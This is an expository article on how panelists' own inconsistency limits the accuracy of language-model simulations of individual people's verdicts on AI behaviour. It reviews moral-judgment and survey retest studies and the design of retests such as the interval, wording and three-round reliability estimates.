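# How respondents' own inconsistency limits the prediction of individual panelists' verdicts

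## Why a person's changing answers limit any prediction of them

People who answer the same opinion question twice, a few weeks apart, often give two different answers. That inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict a particular person's answer, however well they know the person. The limit has recently begun to matter in artificial intelligence, because companies ask members of the public to judge how AI systems ought to behave, and researchers build language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to answer as those people would. Anyone who tests such a model has to decide what score counts as good, and 100% is a poor target if the people themselves would not always repeat their answers when asked again.

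A panelist here is a member of the public whom a company or research group recruits to judge questions of value, such as whether a chatbot's reply was acceptable. A verdict is the answer one panelist gives to one question on one occasion. The same panelist may give a different verdict on the same question later.

### Panels and their limits

If a user asks a chatbot whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the chatbot could take a side, or set out the arguments for and against and leave the user to decide. Its developer has to choose a default, and no expert can look up the right one, so OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, put questions of this kind to the public. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, showed each of them between 5 and 20 prompts, and asked them to rank four possible replies to every prompt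 and explain their ranking. OpenAI then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The disagreements between the two clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the Model Spec in response to some disagreements, deferred others and rejected the rest.

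Public verdicts can also shape a model more directly. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, invited roughly 1,000 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. They could vote on existing rules or add their own, and the company condensed the result into 75 principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the method. Researchers gather the public's preferences on Polis, an online deliberation platform, write them up as a "constitution", and train a language model to follow it. The paper presents this as a remedy for the lack of a settled process for including public input in the training of language models.

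Unlike most tests of AI, these judgments have no answer key. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents the criteria that participants in OpenAI's study rated or wrote for good and bad replies, and these criteria often conflict. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion, a good reply would leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Under another, it would include the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice. Both criteria are reasonable, and no fact about Senegal decides between them. Hitzig and colleagues describe people in such cases as weighing values against each other, such as caution and helpfulness, rather than checking whether an answer is correct.

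When a model predicts a panelist's verdict on acceptability, a tester can check the prediction only against the panelist's own answer. If that answer changes, the standard for judging the prediction changes too. Arithmetic is different because the correct answer stays the same even when a person gets the sum wrong.

Panelists also have time to judge only a small share of the questions developers face. After cleaning their data, Hitzig and colleagues had 986 prompts. A participant who completed the full 20 had seen about 2% of them, and about 17 people gave their opinions on each prompt. Participants in Anthropic's exercise contributed 1,127 statements, and the average person cast 34 votes, about 3% of that number. The relevant questions also change over time. The prompts in OpenAI's study drew on the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. In October 2026 the company reorganized the document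 around five core values, adding some sections and retiring others, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A panel that judged cases under the old text may not have judged the cases that matter under the new one.

### Simulated panelists

Researchers can extend a panel by having a model answer questions that the panelists never saw. A simulated panelist is a language model given information about a real person and told to answer as that person would. Some researchers call it a digital twin or a generative agent.

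Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built simulated panelists from interviews. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life story and their views on current social issues, producing transcripts that averaged about 6,500 words. To question a simulated panelist, the researchers put the person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. After that initial expense, the simulated panelist can answer any question that can be written as text, any number of times. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, describes the intended use as answering "what if" questions, such as how people would react to a new public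 health message.

Other proposals give the model a more active part. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had an AI agent interview a person and then speak for that person in a discussion with other agents. One reason they give is that an agent can attend far more discussions than the person it represents. They add that some topics would require training, and that some decisions rest on information that companies and governments cannot readily share. In their experiment, 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Participants preferred the agents to a single AI system that collected everyone's input and decided alone, but most liked taking part in person even more. Anthis and colleagues recommend using the method to amplify people's contributions, not to replace them.

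For ordinary surveys, *Hybrid Panels* (2026) likewise proposes that people answer some questions and models estimate the answers to others. Asking each person fewer questions might keep more people in the panel and reduce errors in their answers. The proposal keeps people involved because fully synthetic respondents do not yet reproduce human answers well enough. At the start, humans would validate every model-generated answer.

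A simulation can be tested against a group or against an individual. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs large public dialogues about AI, tests models on groups. In CIP's *Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, a model receives a profile of a group, such as young urban women in the United States, and some of the group's past answers. It then predicts what percentage of the group will choose each option on a new question. The test for a simulated panelist is more demanding because it concerns one named individual. Researchers ask the person a set of questions, withhold the answers from the model, put the same questions to it and count the matches. The model's raw accuracy is the share of the person's answers that it matches.

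### The panelist who answers differently two weeks later

A panelist might read a chatbot's reply and call it acceptable, then read the same reply to the same question two weeks later and call it unacceptable. This can happen even if she has learned nothing new about the subject and reads carefully both times, because the reply is a borderline case and strikes her differently the second time.

A simulator that always gives the same answer must get one of these two verdicts wrong, because the panelist answered "acceptable" the first time and "unacceptable" the second. A longer interview or a more capable model would not change this. Varying the simulator's answers would help only if the changes happened to match the panelist's, and the simulator could not predict from her interview when she would change her mind.

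Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched a public collection of ratings of chatbot replies for people who had scored the same reply more than once. One person rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on a 100-point scale on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that a neutral answer can look balanced or evasive, depending on which consideration comes to mind. If this person had instead been asked whether the answer was acceptable, yes or no, and had drawn the line at 70, the two ratings would have become opposite verdicts. The example comes from a set of cases that the researchers selected for inconsistency, so it is evidence that such reversals happen, but not of how common they are.

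It helps to describe such a person by her answer probabilities, the chances that she would pick each option if asked afresh, instead of by a single true opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who prefers reply A to reply B in 75% of contexts has a preference, though a weak one, and that it can be reasonable to train a model on it. They distinguish this from cases in which the rater has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. The rater with the weak preference has answer probabilities of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

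Suppose each of a rater's answers is an independent draw with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of B. A predictor given these probabilities, but not the result of the draw, does best by always predicting A, and on average it will be right 75% of the time. Sometimes predicting B, to imitate the rater's inconsistency, would lower its average accuracy. The best possible average accuracy would be 50% for a rater equally likely to choose A or B, and 100% for one who always chooses A. The average of these best scores over all the people and questions in a test is the ceiling, the highest accuracy a predictor could expect to reach given each person's answer probabilities.

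The ceiling limits the score a predictor can expect, but its actual score can be higher. A simulator may match a panelist's answer to a single borderline question by luck. Over several hundred questions, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so a simulator that still scores well above the ceiling probably has access to information it should not have, such as the answers.

### Dividing by the person's own consistency

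Nobody can observe a panelist's answer probabilities directly. One verdict shows only which option she chose that day, not how close she came to choosing the other. The obvious remedy is to ask her again. The usual measure of consistency is retest agreement, the share of questions to which people give the same answer on two occasions.

Take a panelist who answers 100 questions, and who answers the same 100 again two weeks later. She gives the same answer to 80 of them, so her retest agreement is 80%. A simulator built from her interview matches 70 of her first 100 answers, so its raw accuracy is 70%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

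70 / 80 = 0.875.

The simulator's normalized accuracy is its raw accuracy divided by retest agreement. Park and colleagues made it the main measure of their study, in which all participants completed the same surveys and experiments twice, two weeks apart. They chose it because the chance of simulating a person's attitudes correctly depends on how steady those attitudes are. A score of 1.0 means that the simulator predicts the person's answers as accurately as the person reproduces them two weeks later. The study's best-known figure, 85% on a long-running American survey of social attitudes, is a normalized accuracy.

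The measure's appeal is clearest when comparing several panelists. Suppose the simulator also matches 70 answers out of 100 for a second panelist, who repeats 95 of his own, and 70 for a third, who repeats only 70. Its raw accuracy is the same for all three people, but its normalized accuracy is 0.875 for the first, about 0.74 for the second and 1.0 for the third. That ordering seems fair because the second panelist holds steady views that the simulator has failed to capture, whereas the third is so changeable that it is hard to see how a simulator could have done much better.

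The division is meant to show how much of a simulator's shortfall is due to the simulator itself. In the first example it missed 30 answers, but the panelist herself failed to repeat 20, and it would be unfair to expect the model to match her answers more often than she does. If the model is the cause, paying for a longer interview or a stronger model might recover some of the missing answers. If the panelist's inconsistency is the cause, that money would be wasted, and the developer might do better to reword the question or accept that some people have no firm view on it.

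Dividing by 80 serves this purpose only if 80 is the highest accuracy a simulator could reach. It may not be, because retest agreement compares one changeable set of answers with another, while a simulator only has to make the best guess about one of them. The 70 and the 80 are also separate counts. The ratio would still be 0.875 if the simulator had missed mostly questions on which the panelist never wavered, and a better simulator could have avoided those misses. Whether normalized accuracy correctly separates the simulator's errors from the panelist's inconsistency therefore needs testing, starting with how often people change their answers and why.

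## How often people change their moral and political answers, and why

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), people answered the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and roughly one answer in seven switched sides. These dilemmas are stories in which a character can save several lives only by sacrificing another. In the classic example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person.

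### The same dilemma a week later

Participants read six dilemmas in which one death would save five people, and rated whether the character should act. The seven-point scale ran from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again. The researchers had changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognize. The analysis covers 288 people, nearly all British, who completed both rounds and passed an attention check in each.

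Between the two rounds, 49% of the ratings changed, by an average of almost two points. Many of these changes only made a judgment stronger or weaker, but 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. This share ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. These reversals averaged about three and a half points, so few were small shifts around the midpoint. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Retest agreement is therefore 51% if the two ratings must be identical, about 75% if only the choice between "should", "neither" and "should not" counts, and 86% if only reversals count as changes.

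Most of the reversals came from participants who reversed only one or two of their six judgments. While 46% of participants never reversed a judgment, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two, and only about 5% reversed more. Dropping the few least consistent participants would therefore leave most of the reversals in the data.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also report the correlation between people's ratings in the two rounds, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relationship. It averaged 0.66 across the six dilemmas. An earlier experiment by Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) also found a correlation of 0.66, but between each person's average answers over five sacrificial dilemmas. Participants judged each dilemma with a yes or a no, and some did so again at least eight days later. Because averaging partly cancels chance variation, the single answers in that experiment,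 which are the kind a simulated panelist has to match, were probably less steady than 0.66 suggests.

The available comparisons show little sign that people waver more on sacrificial dilemmas than on ordinary moral questions, even though the dilemmas are unusual and deliberately set one moral concern against another. Two research teams found retest correlations between 0.46 and 0.82 for the five scales of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with general moral statements. The result for the dilemmas falls in the middle of that range, although the studies used different scales and different gaps between rounds.

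### Did they change their minds for a reason?

If a person revises her answer to a dilemma after thinking it over and finding a better argument, a researcher would not want to treat the new answer as noise. To see how many changes were of this kind, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round after another 6 to 8 days, and they included 241 people in that analysis. They reasoned that a change made for a reason should last, but people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change again than people who had kept theirs. Their odds of a further shift were about three times as high, and their odds of a further reversal were about five times as high.

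Random variation around a steady leaning would produce this pattern. Suppose a question has two options and a person answers independently each time, with fixed probabilities. If her first two answers differ, the second is equally likely to be either option, so her third will differ from the second half the time, whether she leans 50 to 50 or 90 to 10. Someone who had changed her mind for good would keep her new answer. This result follows from a simple model and the experiment did not test it directly, but it explains why going back and forth counts as evidence against considered change.

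The participants' own reports fit the same interpretation. Almost half had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between rounds, but only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. These people accounted for 17% of the shifts between the first two rounds and 19% of the reversals, so they changed their ratings hardly more often than everyone else. The 17% if anything overstates the share of shifts that came from reasoned change, because it includes every shift these people made, even on dilemmas they had not reconsidered.

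Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested participants' reflectiveness and open-mindedness, assuming that reflective people would revise their judgments more. The scores hardly predicted who changed their judgments. They concede that people often misjudge the causes of their own decisions and that one of their scales worked poorly, so they may have missed some reasoned changes. They did not run the stronger test of asking participants to reflect harder and measuring the effect.

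### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Asking people the same question twice can show that their answers change, but measuring how strongly a person leans toward one answer requires asking many times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In the larger second study, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and the number of elderly people who depended on them. Each session contained 60 choices, including six that appeared in every session, with the patients' positions or the order of the features shuffled to hide the repetition. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in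 the second.

On repeated pairs where nearly all participants agreed with one another, individuals chose the same patient at least 99% of the time. On contested pairs, they departed from their own usual choice about 10% of the time in the first study and 12% to 14% of the time in the second. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study made the same choice every time on every repeated pair.

Subtracting those percentages from 100 overstates retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer on two occasions. Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers that match that person's most common answer. Someone who picks patient A in eight sessions out of ten is therefore 80% stable, but only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of those answers match, or 64%. By the same logic, the averages and spreads reported for the second study imply retest agreement of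 around 80% on the contested pairs of patients. This figure is calculated from the published results, and the researchers do not report it themselves.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, used more people and fewer sessions. It analyzed 404 participants who completed between three and five sessions, each of which included six repeated pairs shown twice. By the same measure of stability, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time. They did so least when nearly every feature favored the same patient, and more when some features favored one patient and some the other.

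People were less consistent when the decision was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight she gave to every feature, used the weights to score both patients, and found that people were less consistent when the two scores were close. Keswani and colleagues found the same association. They estimated the weights only from choices that were not repeated, so that a person's wavering on a repeated pair could not affect the weights used to explain it. Accidental choices were rare in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, where a window asked participants to confirm every choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. Having too many differences to keep in mind was not the cause either, since participants were 99% stable on one pair in which the patients differed on all five features.

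They conclude from this that the inconsistency is more than random noise, because it depends on how people deliberate. That goes a little too far, since a person choosing at random between two nearly equal options would also waver most on the closest decisions. The finding does show that a person's answers will be less steady on questions she finds close, where her answer probabilities are nearer to one half. This is a problem for anyone building a simulated panelist because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, close cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line, but her answers to them are the least dependable.

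Inconsistency also makes people harder to tell apart. Boerstler and colleagues trained statistical models on participants' choices and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person, each trained on a single session, agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people, each trained on all of that person's sessions, agreed on about 74%. Some of the disagreement within a person comes from the modelling, since models trained on answers from a perfectly consistent artificial rule agreed only 88% of the time. Training on all sessions also reduces noise, which tends to raise the agreement between different people. Even allowing for that, a single session of 60 choices gave only a rough picture of how one person differed from others.

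### Converse: many people have no opinion to report

Political scientists have argued about changing answers for much longer than moral psychologists have. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side both times, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This retest agreement is lower than the 79.5% that Park and colleagues found for their participants on the General Social Survey, because two years leave far more room for real change than two weeks do.

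Converse, however, found little sign in the data that people's opinions had really changed. If they had been evolving, people's second-round answers should have predicted their third-round answers better than their first-round answers did, because they were more recent. The first-round answers predicted just as well. He proposed that on any given issue, some people have a firm opinion and always report it, while everyone else has no opinion and answers as if flipping a coin. He tested this on a question about whether government or private enterprise should provide things like housing and electrical power, an abstract issue on which events in those years were unlikely to change anyone's mind. His model fitted the answers almost perfectly. It fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had really moved from one opinion to another.

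Converse anticipated the objection that the questions were bad. He replied that the same question worked well for some people and not at all for others. Respondents who had brought up an issue spontaneously elsewhere in their interviews gave much steadier answers on that issue. He took this to mean that the wording alone could not be at fault.

If Converse is right, no simulator can do better than chance on people who have no opinion, however much it knows about them, but it could in principle predict everyone else's answers perfectly. Better wording would help little. Reflection or information might help, but it would do so by giving people an opinion they did not have before, so the panel's second verdict would be about something these people had only just begun to care about. A developer might prefer to let them say that they have no view. Converse similarly recommended that public opinion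 researchers exclude people from the analysis of issues on which they have no opinion.

Converse's account fits some AI questions better than others. Few members of the public, for example, will have a settled view on how a chatbot should treat an obscure regulatory dispute. The account fits the sacrificial dilemmas poorly, because the reversals were spread over many people who were steady on most of the other dilemmas. It also does not explain why participants in the kidney studies were almost perfectly consistent on easy pairs but wavered on hard ones. It allows for people who have opinions on some issues and not on others, but its sharp division between firm opinions and random answers excludes someone who usually picks the same patient and occasionally does not.

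### Achen: steady opinions and noisy questions

Christopher Achen's 1975 reply, *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, starts from the possibility that almost everyone has a real opinion and that surveys record it badly. On this account, each answer is the person's steady position plus a new error. Vague questions are a large source of the error. A person asked whether the government should do more about housing may think of rents one time and taxes the next, so her answer may change even though her views on rents and taxes have not.

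This account explains Converse's most striking evidence equally well. If people's positions stay fixed and their errors are new each time, answers from any two rounds will be equally similar, so an old answer predicts a new one as well as a recent answer does. The pattern rules out steady drift, but it is consistent with both a minority of people answering at random and everybody answering with some error. These two explanations imply different limits on the accuracy of simulations, even when the retest figure is the same.

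Achen's explanation is the most encouraging one for people who write survey questions. If vague questions cause the error, clearer wording should raise retest agreement, and with it the accuracy any simulator could reach. Averaging answers to several questions on one topic should also help, because the errors partly cancel. A better simulator could learn a respondent's steady position more exactly, but it could not predict the error in a particular answer. More reflection would help only if it led people to read the question the same way each time.

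The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a companion to the kidney studies, show that when a description left out information, participants could fill it in with different assumptions at different times and so reach different decisions. A developer could supply the missing detail, but rewording would not have prevented other changes in the interviews. Some participants changed their view of whether a patient's dependents should matter as soon as the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another first said that working hours should not count, but then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant.

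### Zaller and Feldman: answers made on the spot

Those interviews suggest that people may have reasons for several answers without having chosen between them. This is the central idea of *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992). Zaller and Feldman doubt that most people have opinions as specific as a typical survey question. They assume that most people are conflicted about most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. For example, someone may care about both free speech and the harm that speech can do. Whether she approves of a chatbot's blunt answer then depends on which she happens to be thinking about.

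On this account, a person has real considerations, the theory's term for these ideas, and her inconsistency does not come from a lack of views or from poor measurement. The probability that she gives each answer depends on how many considerations favor each side and how easily each comes to mind. People therefore answer less consistently when their considerations are more evenly split. This fits the kidney studies well, in which people wavered when the features they cared about favored different patients.

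A question could then steady people's answers by reminding everyone of the same considerations every time. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, compared questions with and without such reminders and found only modest support for this idea. The reminders also changed which side people supported on two of the four issues tested, so a developer who used them to steady a panel's answers might also push those answers toward one side.

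Improving the simulator could help somewhat more under this account than under the others. An interview can reveal which considerations a person holds and how they balance, which is enough to predict her more likely answer. Predicting when she will depart from it would require information about what was on her mind that day, such as a news story or a conversation at breakfast. Some of this information could be obtained in principle, but a transcript recorded weeks earlier will not contain it. Reflection should also help, because someone who recalls more of her considerations before answering should depend less on which one came to mind first, though she would still waver if they were evenly balanced.

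### Jenke and King: randomness in the person

Much of this debate rests on surveys repeated after months or years, when both opinions and circumstances could have changed. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, shortened the gap to a few minutes. In most of their 59 surveys, they asked people to choose between two invented political candidates, each described by a list of attributes, then posed several similar choices before repeating the first one. People did not seem to notice the repetition among so many similar lists, and none of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier project with the same design mentioned it. Across the 53 surveys that supplied an estimate, an average of 23% of people gave a different answer the second time.

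Changing opinions can hardly explain this inconsistency, since nothing relevant could have happened in the minutes between the two answers. Jenke and King also argue against both of the older explanations, missing opinions and faulty questions. They reject missing opinions mainly because decades of research, including Achen's, finds consistent patterns in what ordinary citizens want. To test for faulty questions, they rewrote four questions from a major American election survey according to current best practice and randomly assigned people to the old or the new wording. Two of the new versions produced slightly more inconsistency and two slightly less, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. They also tested whether answers depend on what a person has just been thinking about, by placing the same question directly before both copies of the repeated one. This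 made almost no difference, which is evidence against an influence from the previous question, although people's thoughts can come from many other places.

The researchers explain this inconsistency by arguing that human choice is partly random, and that this randomness is part of being human and cannot be removed entirely. To isolate it, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better candidate for them and for the country, then asked them to vote in four contests between A and B. Anyone who wants the better candidate as often as possible should choose A every time, yet 45% of people gave at least one vote to B or otherwise departed from a fixed rule. The average across eight versions of the experiment was about 50%. Many people seem to match their choices to the odds, a habit psychologists call probability matching and have observed in many other settings.

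The experiment shows that people can vary their choices even when they know which option is better. It is weaker evidence about moral verdicts, because respondents who voted for A three times and for B once may have been spreading their risk on purpose, and choosing between candidates with stated odds is very different from judging whether a reply is acceptable. The questions themselves may also contribute to inconsistency. In another experiment, Jenke and King compared 11 survey questions of varying difficulty. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question that asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale of environmental regulation. Some of that gap arises because seven options leave more room for two answers to differ. Jenke and King treat a question's difficulty as one cause of human randomness, but Achen could reasonably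 call the same long question a faulty instrument. Under either interpretation, simpler questions should produce steadier answers, and Jenke and King recommend using them.

They do not expect the remedy to work completely. If they are right, a large share of the inconsistency would remain even if questions were well worded, and no simulator could predict it. The 1,500 artificial respondents that Jenke and King generated with Claude repeated their answers far more reliably than real people did.

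### Careless answers

Some people change their answers because they barely read the question. Jenke and King tested this by limiting how long respondents could spend on each choice. With two seconds, about half gave a different answer the second time, as they would have by answering at random. With six seconds, the share fell to 26%. When respondents chose their own pace, it levelled off at around 22% after about ten seconds. Distraction had a similar effect. People who said they had been very preoccupied before the survey, for instance with money or family, changed their answers about 34% of the time, compared with 21% for people who were not preoccupied at all.

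So inattention explains part of the inconsistency, and it is the part that a research team can most easily reduce. The team can pay people to take their time, keep the survey short, and discard answers given too fast to be serious. But about a fifth of attentive people still changed their answers on these questions. The moral studies also suggest that inattention is not the whole explanation. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had already excluded everyone who failed an attention check. In the second kidney study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice than over those that matched it, apparently because they found the decision hard. On one contested pair, the averages were about 14 and 9 seconds.

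Removing distracted people would make a panel's verdicts steadier, but the panel would no longer represent the public whose judgment the developer wanted. About a third of the respondents in Jenke and King's surveys said they were very or fairly preoccupied, and younger people said so more often than older people. Jenke and King advise researchers who filter people out to state which groups their results still cover, or to recruit more people from the groups that filtering reduced.

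The evidence on time concerns a few extra seconds on a survey page, so we can infer little from it about longer reflection, such as an evening's thought or an argument with a friend. None of these studies randomly assigned people to deliberate at length and then asked them again twice. Ratings in the dilemma experiment became slightly steadier with repetition, with a correlation of 0.74 between the second and third rounds and 12% of ratings crossing the midpoint. The cause might be practice, reflection, or the loss of some less consistent participants.

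### Real changes of mind

A panelist may also change her verdict because her beliefs have changed. Over a week or two, this seems to account for the smaller share of changes, judging by how often people in the dilemma experiment went back and forth. It does happen, though. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's kidney choices in each session and found that the models of one person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues say that researchers would have to ask people for their reasons to tell the two apart.

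Lasting change in people's views is the only cause of inconsistency that better information can overcome in prediction. Keswani and colleagues trained personal models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least consistent participants, error grew with the distance from the training session in three of the four tests, as expected if they were moving away from their earlier views. A simulator with a more recent interview could avoid that added error. But even when training and test answers came from the same sessions, error was 16 percentage points higher for these participants than for the most consistent group, and fresher data would not remove that difference.

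A developer also would not want to remove a real change of mind by rewording the question or averaging the two answers. If a panelist has reconsidered and now finds a reply unacceptable, her first verdict accurately recorded a view she no longer holds. A simulator that still predicts that verdict is out of date, and the remedy is to interview her again.

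## Running the retest: interval, wording, answer scale and who returns

A retest shows that an answer changed, but not why. If a research team waits too long, some panelists will have changed their minds, and their new verdicts will count as inconsistency. If it asks again too soon, some will remember their first answers and repeat them, and the panel will look more consistent than it is. Retest agreement therefore depends partly on how the team runs the second round, and the team has to make most of those choices before it sends out the first questionnaire.

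### How long to wait

A gap of one or two weeks is common in this work. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong waited six to eight days before repeating their moral dilemmas. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used a website that unlocked the second questionnaire only two weeks after a participant had finished the first, as they report in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a revised account of their simulation study.

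The stated gap does not always apply to every question. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe a two-week delay before the repeat round of *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building simulated panelists. But the repeat round, which opened on 25 February 2025, drew on questions from three earlier rounds, which had opened on 29 January, 4 February and 11 February. A participant could therefore see some questions again after about two weeks and others after about four.

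Waiting longer gives people time to forget their answers, but it does not undo the effect of having been asked. In *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) studied people who took part in the General Social Survey (GSS), which Park and colleagues also used, in 2006, 2008 and 2010. They found convincing evidence that taking part once changes later answers to at least some of the survey's questions. A team can check for this effect by withholding a few questions from some panelists until the second round, then comparing their answers with those of panelists who also answered the questions in the first round.

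### Using a third round to separate noise from change

A team needs at least three rounds to tell how much of the inconsistency is real change, and can do so only under certain assumptions. The sociologist David Heise published the three-round method in 1969, and Duane Alwin later adapted it. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applies Alwin's version to 265 GSS questions.

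The method uses a difference in how noise and change build up. Noise is new each time, so it weakens the correlation between the first and third rounds no more than it weakens the correlation between neighbouring rounds. Real change accumulates, so it should make the first and third rounds the least alike. If r12 is the correlation between answers in rounds one and two, and r23 and r13 are the other two correlations, then

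reliability = (r12 × r23) / r13.

Reliability is the share of variation in recorded answers that reflects lasting differences between people rather than noise. Suppose, with invented figures, that answers from neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.60 and answers from the first and third rounds at 0.48. Reliability is then 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.48 = 0.75. Stability, the correlation between people's underlying positions in one round and the next, is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. A team with only two rounds would have just the 0.60, which is reliability multiplied by stability, and could not separate them.

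Now suppose the first and third rounds also correlate at 0.60. Reliability falls to 0.60 and stability rises to 1, so all the inconsistency is noise. Converse's survey showed this pattern.

The formula assumes that errors in different rounds are unrelated, that the question is equally reliable each time, and that a person's next change of position depends only on her current position. Any of these assumptions can fail. A panelist who remembers a careless answer and repeats it carries her error into the next round. The dilemma ratings became steadier with repetition, which suggests that reliability may rise over a series of rounds.

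A real change that later reverses is also counted as noise. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, report that unemployment status, hours worked and weeks worked had lower reliability than most questions about work, which they attribute to the recession. Someone who lost a job and then found another would have lowered the reliability estimate even if she answered truthfully in all three interviews.

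### Comparing two weeks with three rounds

Hout and Hastings (2016) estimated reliability from people the GSS interviewed three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. Of 293 core questions, they found 62 with a reliability above 0.85 and another 71 between 0.70 and 0.85. Answers about facts, especially demography and religion, were generally more reliable than opinions. Questions about racial and gender discrimination and racial stereotypes were particularly unreliable and made up most of the 15 with a reliability below 0.40, which suggests that a panel's answers about contested values may be unreliable too.

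In the supplement to their paper, Park and colleagues set these estimates beside their own two-week results for 131 questions that both surveys asked. For nearly all of them they used a kind of correlation designed for answers in a few categories, which estimates how closely people's underlying leanings match across rounds. The two-week correlation averaged 0.81, against a three-round reliability of 0.73, and it was the higher of the two on 108 of the 131 questions. The gap varied widely by subject:

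| Group of questions | Two-week correlation | Three-round reliability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and family attitudes | 0.75 | 0.57 | +0.18 |
| Confidence in leadership | 0.75 | 0.61 | +0.15 |
| Race and immigration attitudes | 0.70 | 0.57 | +0.13 |
| Demographic facts | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Socioeconomic origin and status | 0.79 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Family origin | 0.85 | 0.98 | −0.13 |
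| All 131 questions | 0.81 | 0.73 | +0.08 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

A two-week correlation should equal reliability multiplied by two-week stability, so real changes of opinion could only push it below the reliability estimate, but it was higher. Park and colleagues infer that opinions changed little in two weeks, and that people either remembered some of their first answers or answered more steadily because they filled in the questionnaire themselves online. They say the two-week retest is, if anything, a generous estimate of how predictable a single answer is.

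That reading is plausible, but we can't tell from this comparison how much memory contributed. The two surveys questioned different people about a decade or more apart, and a correlation also rises when the people in a sample differ more from one another. The pattern across topics fits the memory explanation fairly well. The largest gains are on attitudes, where a remembered answer can replace a fresh judgment, while people can give the same facts about themselves without remembering the survey. However, facts with a reliability of 0.97 had almost no room to improve. The shortfall on social background may have arisen because Park and colleagues' questionnaire recorded years of education only up to 12.

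The three-round estimates are imprecise too. Some of the stability estimates were above 1, the maximum for a true correlation, with the highest at 1.04, even though more than 1,400 people answered each of the survey's questions on public spending. With a panel of a few hundred, the estimate for any single question would be much rougher, so it would be better to average over many questions.

### Repeating the question without making it memorable

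A team can also make recall harder by disguising the repetition. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names, matching the new ones to the old in gender, ethnicity and length. They worried that participants who recognized the stories might answer as they thought the researchers wanted. In a panel on chatbot replies, a team could change the user's name or home town in the same way, but not the reply itself, because even a small change of tone might affect whether it is acceptable.

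Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also showed each participant the dilemmas in the same order both times, whereas Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the layout of their kidney questions. With shuffling, any effect of the layout counts as inconsistency. If the simulator has to predict answers to one fixed questionnaire, a retest with that questionnaire is the fairer comparison.

When a study includes an experiment, each person has to stay in the same condition for the retest. In one of Park and colleagues' five experiments, participants read about a nursing home employee who had switched patients' medications. Some learned that the switch was intentional and others that it was not. A person who read one version in the first test and the other in the retest would have a good reason to respond differently, and researchers would wrongly count the change as inconsistency. Park and colleagues therefore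 kept each person in their original condition, as did Toubia and colleagues. A company that randomly varies a chatbot's reply, or the order in which panelists see several replies, needs to record which version each person saw and show it again in the retest.

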